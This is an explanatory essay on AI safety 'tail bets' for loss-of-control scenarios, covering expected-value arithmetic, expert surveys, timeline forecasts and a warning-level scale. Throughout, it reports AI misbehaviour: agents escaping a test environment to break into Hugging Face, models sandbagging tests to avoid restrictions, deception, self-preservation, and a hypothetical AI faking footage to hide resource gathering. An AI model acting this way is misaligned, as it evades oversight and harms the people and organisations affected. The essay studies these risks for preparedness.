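# AI safety bets meant for worst-case scenarios: what they are and how far they can be trusted

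## What a tail bet is and which scenarios it is meant for

In AI safety, a tail bet is a project that would be valuable mainly in a tail scenario, an unlikely but very damaging course of events. The name comes from the thin ends, or tails, of a probability distribution. The scenarios here are AI catastrophes that arrive without warning, follow a sudden leap in what AI systems can do, or strike when no government is able to respond. Proposed preparations range from mathematical research on the nature of goals to ways of feeding a population that has lost its electricity. All of them would matter most if the usual safety plans did not work. The value of each depends on how likely its scenario is and how much it would help.

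*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, shows what the usual plans need. It outlines a law for the most advanced ("frontier") AI models. Under this law, a company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would run their own tests. Independent evaluators with roughly an employee's access would check that the company's safeguards work as described. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. If a model was significantly stronger than earlier ones, the company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later models.

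Suppose one of these models is dangerous and would, given the chance, disable the monitoring around it and copy itself to other machines. The outline works for this model if the testers notice the danger, if the model is only slightly stronger than its predecessor (so the safeguards that contained the predecessor still work), and if the government can order the company to stop and can enforce that order.

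If nobody notices a problem, the model behaves well in every test, the company files a clean risk assessment, and the agency has no grounds to block anything. The waiting period still applies, but nobody knows what to look for during it. It also delays progress less than one might think. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if it took effect in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement.

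In another scenario, testers can see that something is wrong, but the model is far stronger than any they have handled. Safeguards that engineers tuned on a weaker model may fail during the tests themselves, and an order against releasing the model would then come too late. Amodei would let the agency lengthen the waiting period substantially, but that helps only if the model stays contained in the meantime.

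Finally, without a capable government, nobody can make a reluctant company stop, even if everyone understands the problem and has the tools to deal with it. A careful company may hold back voluntarily. Lifland reports that Anthropic has committed to a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, but that commitment does not bind its competitors.

### Warning, continuity and functioning states

A *warning* is an event or measurement that shows the danger is real, early enough for people to act. There may be no warning if a model conceals what it can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to shape, found that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. It also describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would bring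 restrictions. An incident could also move too fast for any warning to come in time. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), a framework for handling AI emergencies, describes how some incidents could run faster than people can make decisions, and compares one type to a flash crash in a financial market.

In another scenario, nobody may be watching what the AI does. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, and OpenAI did not find out for a week. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

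This case is hard to interpret. The alarm came too late for the break-in itself, but it may have come in time to prevent something worse. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei cited the incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) as one of two reasons for wanting to slow AI development. A pessimist can reply that the monitoring failed and only the agents' limited abilities kept the damage small. Amodei himself worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

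*Continuity* means AI progress gradual enough that lessons from weaker systems still hold for stronger ones. OpenAI openly relies on it. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to arrive in a single transforming moment. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems and plans to learn from each how to make the next one safe. This can work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use. Staff paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on those failures, and then restored limited access. OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, the same day it found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

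The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, answered OpenAI's general statement in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*. MIRI asks what "continuous" means and objects that OpenAI's plan rests on unproven assumptions.

AI progress that is smooth by one measure can be abrupt by another. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that general AI capabilities will grow fairly smoothly, without large jumps, relative to computing power, research effort and data. It concludes that its approach does not have to withstand arbitrarily capable AI. It bases the assumption partly on history, since large jumps in measures of progress are rare across technologies in general. But it allows that capabilities could still jump relative to time.

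That exception has become important. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Google DeepMind's assumption could still hold, since research effort is one of the inputs. But safety teams need calendar time to learn from each model, and a lesson is of little use if several generations have passed before anyone understands it, unless AI speeds up safety research by as much. So continuity can fail through a new method that gets far more out of the same inputs, or through a feedback loop that produces years of ordinary progress in weeks.

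A *functioning state* is a government able to decide, give lawful orders and have them carried out. A country can lack one because of collapse or capture. In a collapse, war or the disaster itself cuts the power and communications that officials need. For such cases, Gruetzemacher suggests default instructions to follow when nobody can reach the people who control critical infrastructure. In a capture, the machinery of government still works but serves the people, or the AI system, that it ought to restrain.

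The least exotic way is paralysis, in which a government has the power to act but does not use it in time. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in gives some sense of the pace. The attack began in earnest on 8 July and peaked within a week, between 11 and 13 July. On 24 August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a September markup, the session in which a committee amends a bill, and for new language on containing AI models, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Those six weeks are a short time for a legislature, but much longer than the attack took to peak.

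Warning, continuity and functioning states can fail separately. A model might hide dangerous abilities even when progress is gradual and governments are competent. A laboratory might publicly announce an enormous leap that nobody is prepared for, despite the warning. A legislature might fail to act for years while a slow, well-documented danger grows. One failure does tend to make the others more likely, since a sudden jump leaves less time for a warning and a fast incident can make a healthy government as useless as a paralysed one. Still, it matters a great deal which condition is missing, because every bet has dependencies, things it needs in order to work. Unlike a store of food, an automatic shutdown needs a signal to set it off, so it is little use against a danger that nobody can detect.

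### Loss of control

Most of these proposals are meant for one kind of catastrophe, loss of control. Bengio and colleagues define this as a situation where nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". An AI system responsible for such an event is called a rogue AI. In the severe cases they examine, the system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity, such as access to cloud computing or a power grid. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

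The definition is demanding, and the Hugging Face break-in in July probably does not meet it. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, but the economic damage was minimal and the situation was recoverable. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research offer a scale that includes smaller events. "Deviation" covers harm that people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that is difficult but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. The break-in looks like a deviation on that scale.

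The wording matters in practice. Stix and colleagues compared existing definitions of loss of control and found that they differ on basic points. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, does not necessarily treat loss of control as irreversible, while several other definitions imply no clear way back. The researchers expect this confusion to produce false alarms and to make early warnings harder to recognise, because people have not agreed on what counts as loss of control.

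Gruetzemacher builds on the difference between scenarios where regaining control is "extremely costly" and those where it is "impossible". If it is extremely costly, it makes sense to plan how to cut the system off from the computers, networks and power it runs on, and how to remove it before switching anything back on. If it is impossible, a response plan is no use, and all the useful work has to come earlier, to change the world so that regaining control in the same scenario would be only very costly. Permanent loss of control does not have to mean extinction, since humanity could survive but remain permanently marginal.

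### Five families of bets

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents, goals and reasoning are. Its researchers want results that hold for AI of any capability, the requirement that Google DeepMind's researchers set aside. It is mainly a bet against continuity, because a sufficiently general theory might still apply if lessons from today's models no longer do.

Hardening means changing systems so that even a very capable attacker cannot easily misuse or disable them. It is meant to rely on physical and mathematical limits that bind even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. Gruetzemacher's examples include autonomous machines whose hardware requires cryptographic authorisation, and energy infrastructure that people can quickly shut down by physical means.

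Emergency mechanisms are ways to stop or contain AI systems at short notice. A kill switch is any means of stopping a system quickly, from revoking an account to cutting the power. A pre-committed mechanism is a response planned before the emergency, including what triggers it, who has authority over it and what it does. A circuit-breaker is an automatic version that acts at a set threshold and resets soon afterward, like the rule that halts US stock trading when prices fall too fast.

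Societal resilience is a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. It would help in many disasters unrelated to AI. It also supports the emergency mechanisms. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a drastic shutdown if they know that supplies of food, medicine and power can withstand it.

The last family is for scenarios where much of this has failed. It covers how people could survive without electricity, communications, industrial supply chains or a national government, whether a rogue AI destroyed them or people shut them down to stop it. It deals mainly with food, water, heat and local organisation.

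### Evidence without a full trial

Developers can practise an ordinary safety plan. OpenAI could pause one model, learn from its failures and try again, and Lifland counts practice among the benefits of Anthropic's 14-day waiting period. Nobody can fully test a tail bet. Engineers can disconnect one data centre as a test, but not all of them. Researchers cannot check a theorem about superintelligent agents against a real one, because none exists. Officials can rehearse an emergency around a table, but they know it is only an exercise. A partial trial can reveal that a bet is broken, but passing one is much weaker evidence that the bet would work when needed.

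Waiting for something better is also risky, because for tail bets the conclusive data would be the catastrophe itself. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, and may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence instead. Theorems show what follows from stated assumptions, no matter how capable the agent is. Physical limits make some actions impossible for any attacker. Engineering estimates indicate how much equipment, time and collateral damage a global shutdown would involve, and legal analysis shows who could lawfully order one. Exercises show how people decide under pressure in a simulated crisis, and real disruptions such as blackouts show how they cope with actual losses. Models of food and energy supply cover conditions that no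 modern society has lived through. Expert judgement fills the remaining gaps, the largest of which is how likely any of these scenarios is.

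## The arithmetic of betting on unlikely worlds

The value of a tail bet is roughly a product. Take the probability that its scenario happens (s), multiply it by the probability that the bet still works inside that scenario (w), and multiply again by the gain in the chance of a good outcome if it does work (g), in percentage points. Then subtract any harm the project does in ordinary worlds (h), weighted by how likely those are:

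value = s × w × g − (1 − s) × h

Suppose, for illustration, that a scenario has a 5% chance of happening, a bet has a 25% chance of working in it, and a working bet adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome. If the bet does no harm, its expected value is 0.05 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.025 points. A mainstream project of the same cost might have a 60% chance of working and add only 0.5 points if it does. Its expected value is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 points, twelve times as much.

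The value of w is easy to overestimate because it has to describe the scenario, not normal conditions. An automatic shutdown that succeeds in nine drills out of ten may still have a w near zero if the scenario comes without warning.

Harm is easy to underestimate. In the example, ordinary worlds are 19 times as likely as the scenario, and the bet works only a quarter of the time even if the scenario happens. So a side effect that does about 0.026 points of harm in ordinary worlds cancels the bet's expected benefit, although it is 76 times smaller than the 2-point gain. A kill switch that hackers or a panicking official could misuse might well do that much damage. For societal resilience, the harm term h may be negative, because stronger power grids and food reserves also help in ordinary disasters. The project could then be worth its cost even if the AI scenario never happens.

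The ranking can also reverse if very few people work on the tail bet. Fields tend to find their easiest results early, so an extra researcher usually adds more to a small field than to a large one. Suppose the figures above hold for two fields of equal size, and that each doubling of a field adds the same amount of progress. An extra person's contribution is then inversely proportional to the field's size, so that person adds more value in the tail field only if it is less than a twelfth the size of the mainstream one. With 600 people in mainstream work, that means fewer than 50. If progress instead grows with the square root of a field's size, an extra person's contribution falls more slowly as the field grows, and the tail field must be less than 1/144 the size of the mainstream one, or about four people.

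The figure of 600 is close to the real size of technical AI safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted the equivalent of 604 full-time staff, and its table lists MIRI under agent foundations with ten people and a closing year of 2024. (MIRI still exists, but said in its 2024 strategy update that policy and communications would probably take priority over research.) Agent foundations may therefore be small enough to pass if the threshold is 50 people, but probably not if it is four. However, a field can also be empty because people looked and found nothing, and some projects achieve nothing below a minimum size. Adjusting for neglect would also count it twice if the 2 points already describe what one more project would add to the field as it stands.

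Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, attempts this kind of arithmetic with real estimates. It compares worlds where AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045, and it accounts for how good the future would be if humanity avoided an AI takeover, which the formula above leaves out. Taylor put this value at 0.21 for the 2027 world and 0.27 for the 2035 world, and MacAskill put it at 0.044 and 0.068. Work aimed at 2027 therefore has to reduce takeover risk by 29% more than work aimed at 2035 to be equally valuable by Taylor's numbers, and by 54% more by MacAskill's.

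The two researchers' estimates of the values differ by a factor of four or five. Their estimates of the ratio are much closer, which is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have reversed the ranking. I trust the extra factor more than the numbers.

The factor matters a good deal for bets on collapse, because if survivors without a government could expect a future only half as good, helping them survive would be worth half as much.

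### The logistic argument

Some worlds are nearly safe and others nearly hopeless, whatever anyone does. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, builds an argument on this in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). Suppose the chance of success, p, is a logistic function of how much progress researchers make minus how hard the problem is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(progress − difficulty))

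The curve is S-shaped, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Its slope, the value of a little extra progress, is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. The slope is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0099 when p is 1% or 99%, so extra effort does about 25 times as much good at even odds as in a world that is almost certainly lost or saved.

The idea goes back to *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 MIRI dialogue by the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, a security expert considers a careless drone company whose odds of building a secure product are 1,000,000 to 1 against. Good advice might improve the odds fivefold, to 200,000 to 1 against, which adds only 0.0004 percentage points to the company's chance of success. The expert would rather help a project that starts with a 15% chance, which the same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise to about 47%.

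Shlegeris concludes that people who put the chance of doom below 50% should focus on worlds that are worse than they expect, while people who put it above 50% should focus on better ones. This supports tail bets only for optimists, and only for fairly extreme optimists once the probability of each world is counted. Suppose a tail scenario has a 5% chance of happening and even odds of a good outcome, while ordinary worlds have a 90% chance of ending well. Multiplying each world's probability by its chances of a good and a bad outcome, extra effort is worth 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125 in the tail and 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0855 in ordinary worlds, nearly seven times as much. Effort in the tail is worth more only if ordinary worlds have more than about a 98.7% chance of ending well. If the tail scenario has only a 1% chance of a good outcome, effort there is worth about 0.0005.

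Someone can give humanity a 50% chance overall without believing in any evenly balanced world. They may think the problem is equally likely to be very easy or very hard, with a 99% chance of success in the first case and 1% in the second. Extra effort is then worth 0.0099 in both cases. So we can't infer much about where a person's effort matters most from their overall estimate of doom, unless they also say how that estimate is spread across different worlds.

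The S-shape is an assumption, and nobody has data to fit the curve. It suits problems where many small contributions add up, but works less well for a food reserve, where each extra tonne feeds about as many people as the last until everyone has enough.

Crowding can outweigh the slope too. One commenter on Shlegeris's post argued that if everybody else works on the 50% worlds and nobody on the 90% worlds, the 90% worlds are probably the better choice. The slope at 90% doom is 0.09, so if effort has the diminishing returns described earlier, a 90% world becomes the better choice once it is about 2.8 times less crowded than a 50% world. A 99% world would need to be 25 times less crowded. The commenter added that many ideas and skills carry over from one world to another, so the choice of world matters less than the argument implies.

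*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks possible worlds by political will. It estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% where countries cooperate strongly, rising to 75% where almost nobody makes an effort. It recommends working mainly on the worlds in between, where a leading company has a few months to spare for safety or a small team inside the company has limited computing power.

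### Reasons for worst-case thinking

Expected value is only one reason to plan for bad worlds, and Shlegeris mainly complains that people confuse it with other reasons. These reasons call for different answers to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched.

If the reason for a bet is its expected value, its defenders should agree with critics who say the scenario is unlikely. Effort may still do the most good there, and critics can dispute the estimates behind that claim.

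The odds are different when an intelligent adversary chooses what happens. Suppose ten clever people check the plans of an AI that wants to harm them. Even if only a tiny fraction of possible plans would get past them, the AI will look for those plans, so their rarity offers little protection. Shlegeris thinks training is different because no adversary is steering the process towards a hostile AI, so if half of the models it might produce were safe, people would have a 50% chance of getting a safe one. In hardening, a defence that blocks 99% of possible attacks may have a w far below 99%, because a capable attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

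To make codes robust, cryptographers design them as if an eavesdropper reads every message. They don't believe this is usually true, but a code that survives such an eavesdropper also works when nobody is listening. According to *Security Mindset*, an explanatory page on the forum LessWrong, they want arguments that make as few assumptions as possible, each very certain, and end in a meaningful guarantee.

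This reason can raise a bet's expected value a lot, since a robust result is useful in ordinary worlds as well. Suppose the 25% bet from the first example is a theory that also has a 25% chance of working in the other 95% of worlds. It would match the mainstream project if it added about 1.2 points there. The gain depends on a solution to the hard case also solving the easy one. That may be true of a theorem about agents of any capability, but it isn't true of a plan to feed people without electricity, which does nothing to prevent a slow loss of control while the power still works.

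A fourth reason is that the worst case can be easier to think about, as Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, argues in *My research methodology* (2021). Christiano looks for training methods that avoid "egregious misalignment", in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. He alternates between proposing a method and telling a plausible story of how it fails. For example, people might train an AI to choose plans whose predicted results look good on video. The AI could then find a plan to gather resources unnoticed and use them to fake the footage. Christiano does not know whether this would happen, but he rejects a method if he can tell one plausible story of it failing.

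This approach is fast because inventing one failure takes less time than measuring how a system behaves in practice. Researchers can use simple, extreme cases and do not need to know what future AI will look like. Christiano put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%, and thought a failed search would probably still identify the cases that make the problem hard. But Christiano also named feasibility as one of the biggest worries about the approach, and gave about even odds that there would be no big theoretical insight and only experiments would matter.

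In the comments, Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's description of egregious misalignment as an extreme and somewhat strange failure. Yudkowsky considered it the default, and said nobody could yet even sketch code that avoids it. Christiano compared it to a computer that starts sending a user's keystrokes to a stranger after opening a malicious file, which may be the default for careless software but which good design should prevent. Their underlying disagreement is about w. Ease of reasoning makes research cheaper and quicker, but it isn't evidence that a solution exists. The reader who raised crowding also expected most worst-case assumptions to make the problem impossible.

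Another reason Shlegeris mentions is that many unlikely dangers can add up. If a hundred independent disasters each have a 0.5% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about 39%. That is a good reason not to dismiss them all, and it favours projects that would help in many of the scenarios, but it does not make a bet on any single one more valuable.

### Playing to your outs

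In April 2022 Yudkowsky, who thought humanity was very likely doomed, advised people to concentrate on raising the log odds of survival, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of survival. He called this "dying with dignity". *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* describes the advice as a change of goal, from survival, which either happens or does not, to improving the log odds, which people can always try to do a little. The phrase "play to your outs" comes from Jeffrey Ladish's reply, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). Ladish agreed with the strategy but found the slogan depressing. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, an out is a card that would let a losing player win. A good player who is far behind works out which cards could still save the game and plays as if one of them will come.

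Log odds may help with motivation, but they are a poor way to compare scenarios. Doubling the odds counts the same whether it moves the chance of survival from 33% to 50% or from 0.001% to 0.002%. Anyone who adds up these gains across scenarios will value hopeless worlds far too highly. For the overall chance of survival, log odds and probability rank actions the same way, because whatever raises one raises the other.

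Yudkowsky's advice included a warning against making a convenient assumption just because everyone is doomed if it is false. People who do this once tend to do it again. Three independent assumptions with a 20% chance each have only a 0.8% chance of all being true, so a plan that needs all three will almost certainly not apply to the real world. One commenter on Ladish's post recalled Yudkowsky saying that a person can get away with this about once. Ladish accepted the danger, but distinguished it from working on one necessary part of a larger plan while the other parts are still uncertain. That seems to me an accurate description of how research works, provided that estimates of the part's value account for the chance that the rest arrives in time.

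Mainstream plans also depend on several assumptions holding together. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* counts eight conditions in Google's safety plan of April 2025 and argues that the plan fails if any one of them does. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, all eight would hold only 43% of the time. Replacing the 60% in the first example with 43% lowers the mainstream project's figure to about 0.22 points, still almost nine times that of the tail bet. Plans do better when they include alternatives, so that one part can make up for the failure of another.

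Ladish's critics mostly worried about harm. They pointed out that nobody knows all of humanity's outs the way a Magic player knows the cards in the deck, so someone who plays to the few they can think of may ruin others they never noticed. One commenter argued that it is much easier to invent a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem. Another observed that a drastic action might be worth taking if it improved the chance of survival by 2% but not by 0.02%, yet following the slogan would mean taking it in both cases as long as it was the best out available.

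Ladish replied that most violent or crazy plans are bad plans, that people drawn to them tend to execute them poorly, and that the bigger problem was a shortage of people trying to make good plans. This reply addresses the worry about violence better than the worry about ignorance. Even a careful, well-meaning group can damage an out it doesn't know about, and in the formula a small harm across all the ordinary worlds can cancel a large gain in a rare one.

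### Success without heroics

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, questions whether the situation is desperate enough for this kind of thinking. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023), Karnofsky says that a plan suits cases where people fail by default and must reach several unusual goals to succeed, whereas AI risk calls for a playbook, a set of measures that each help somewhat. This view follows from Karnofsky's earlier argument that humanity has a fair chance, above 10%, of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety community hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries.

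The argument relies on some luck and fairly ordinary measures. Companies might train AI "watchdogs" to find faults in other AIs, attack their own models to expose bad behaviour, or train models using information about their internal states. If these measures produced safe, roughly human-level AIs, those AIs could outnumber dangerous ones and help contain them. Karnofsky compares imperfect measures to a mosquito net with holes, which may still prevent malaria.

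Karnofsky considered the usual objections plausible but gave each less than a 50% chance of being right. Together, they could still make the hopeful picture more likely wrong than right. If three independent objections each had a 40% chance of being right, and any one of them would be fatal, the hopeful picture would have a 78% chance of being wrong. It also depended on how companies trained models in 2023, mostly by imitating human text and with little reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results. Karnofsky expected that balance to shift in a more dangerous direction.

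Still, even a modest chance of success affects the arithmetic. At 10%, the slope of the logistic curve is 0.09, about nine times the slope at 1%, and ordinary worlds are by definition far more likely than any tail scenario. A pessimist who accepts Karnofsky's 10% therefore has a strong reason to keep working on ordinary safety measures. To justify switching, they would need a tail bet that is very neglected or that also helps in ordinary worlds.

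## Expert judgement on how likely a catastrophe without warning is

When the missing condition is warning, the probability of a tail scenario (s in the formula above) depends on the chance of an AI catastrophe and the chance that nobody gets a usable warning of it. Several groups have estimated the first, or something close to it, but the second rests mostly on arguments about how a loss of control would unfold.

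### Surveys of catastrophe

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together superforecasters (generalists with an excellent record on geopolitical questions) and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers. After months of forecasting and debate, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and the debate had barely narrowed the gap.

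A larger panel gave much higher figures, but it was answering a much looser question. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* collected judgements from 272 experts on 24 AI risks. The full paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes a Delphi study with three rounds in late 2025. In a Delphi study, participants answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and can then revise their own. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 10% or more if nobody adds new safeguards. With cost-effective safeguards, they still put the chance above 5% for all 24.

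"Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, and Hurricane Katrina caused that much damage. The risks that stayed above 10% even with safeguards include environmental harm and inequality, which are unlikely to arrive overnight. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be 85%. The risks overlap, so the panel's answers imply a lower chance. The researchers did not ask about warning, and 10% is clearly not an estimate of sudden loss of control.

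Bengio and colleagues do not reduce the disagreement about loss of control to one number. Experts can differ over whether AI systems will have the ability, the tendency or the opportunity that a severe case requires. Two people might expect the same abilities by 2030 and still differ on whether an AI system would use them against its operators. The abilities are uncertain too. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Of these, only dramatic acceleration clearly threatens continuity.

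Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked experts about remedies for catastrophic harms, not how likely those harms are. Their Delphi study at RAND, an American research organisation, asked 24 US experts about 11 categories of law and policy over three rounds in January and February 2025. The experts considered voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising. They ranked mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors last. They grew more sceptical about feasibility over the rounds, and thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years.

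The panel had only 24 people, so one person changing their mind would move a result by about four percentage points, and they answered well over a year before the Hugging Face break-in. The ratings also combine desirability with feasibility, so a low score for mandatory audits does not mean that audits would miss a dangerous model. Still, the study bears directly on whether a functioning state will act in time, and its results for the United States are discouraging. MIT concluded from its own panel that voluntary action is not enough and that AI needs enforceable rules. The study and MIT could both be right, in which case governments are least likely to adopt the measures that are needed.

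### How much time is left

On 10 November 2026, two groups published very different views of the next few years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human researchers in the world working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

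Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues infer that AI sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, there was less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

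They then projected the trend in several ways. A straight-line extrapolation puts the arrival of the superhuman researcher in the third quarter of 2027. Extrapolating from what staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. Most of these methods rely on METR's estimate or on data about Anthropic, so they could easily all be wrong together, despite their apparent agreement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. At the bottom of METR's range, AI would be speeding up progress by only about 1.2 times.

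The group's dates have moved a lot this year. In April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought one member's median for full automation of coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change and somewhat more confidence, and then the November shock followed. Forecasters should revise their forecasts when the evidence changes, but a preparedness plan based on one quarter's median date may be out of date by the next.

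If the November forecast is right, the case for continuity is much weaker, because safety teams would have months, or perhaps only weeks, to turn lessons from one generation of models into protection against the next. The government action that RAND's panel thought unlikely within five to ten years would come far too late, and only preparations already in place or made very quickly would help.

The other group thinks there will be more time. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect capabilities to improve quickly, but they think AI will have its effects only as fast as people and organisations change. For example, AI might find drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. The idea comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity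 and the internet.

Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI research will automate itself as smoothly as the forecasters assume. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets METR's evidence as showing no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. The findings are compatible so far, because AI could double the pace of research by doing the checkable parts while people choose the questions. The main disagreement is whether AI will soon be able to choose the questions too. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the open-ended tests on each new generation of models, which should help to settle this.

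Bottlenecks in adopting AI protect against some dangers much better than others. A hospital has to adopt an AI system before it can change medicine, which gives regulators and doctors time to react. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without Hugging Face having to adopt anything first. So society may well change gradually while an attack still happens in days. This is one reason to build resilience, which Kapoor and colleagues call the most neglected defence.

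### Indications and warning

Intelligence agencies watch for slow-building threats using a method called indications and warning. Analysts first list what an enemy would probably do before an attack, such as moving fuel, cancelling leave and setting up field hospitals. They then look for evidence of each item and raise the alert level as the evidence accumulates. They track many signs because any one of them means little by itself, but ten in a week may mean war.

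Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply this method to AI for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. An *indicator* is a behaviour that could in theory signal a coming loss of control, and an *indication* is documented evidence that it has happened. They propose seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of goals that only looked right in training, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. All seven have already appeared in some form. The alert levels run from 0 to 5:

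| Level | What analysts would see |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Normal operation |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in deployed systems, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Multiple incidents with a consistent pattern across deployments |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
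| 5 | Broken control mechanisms, failed corrections and harm at scale |

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma distinguishes level 3 from level 4 by whether people can still reverse the situation. They can at level 3 but may be starting to lose that ability at level 4, so policymakers need to act before then.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think loss of control will most likely emerge gradually, which would give this method time to work. Their paper is based mainly on four closed meetings of a working group, along with expert interviews and two simulated crises, so their forecast is informed opinion. The paper does not address loss of control involving artificial general intelligence, so the forecast is weakest for the sudden leaps that many tail bets are meant for.

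The Hugging Face break-in is also hard to place on the scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1. But it was a real attack on another company, which suggests at least level 2, and it did measurable harm, which is listed under level 4. Careful analysts could disagree about whether it was a minor laboratory incident or close to an emergency.

### The case for no usable warning

A more basic difficulty is that several of the seven indicators are forms of hiding, whereas an army can't easily hide its fuel trucks. As models get better at hiding, observers could see fewer indications while the danger rises. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release because models can often recognise tests. Measurement is getting harder even without deception, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study of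 public models (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

Optimists can answer that weak models will hide things badly before strong ones hide them well, so people should catch some clumsy attempts first. Researchers have caught many, though nobody knows how many they missed. The argument is good as long as models improve gradually. After a large leap, the first model that seriously tries to deceive its developers might already be good at it.

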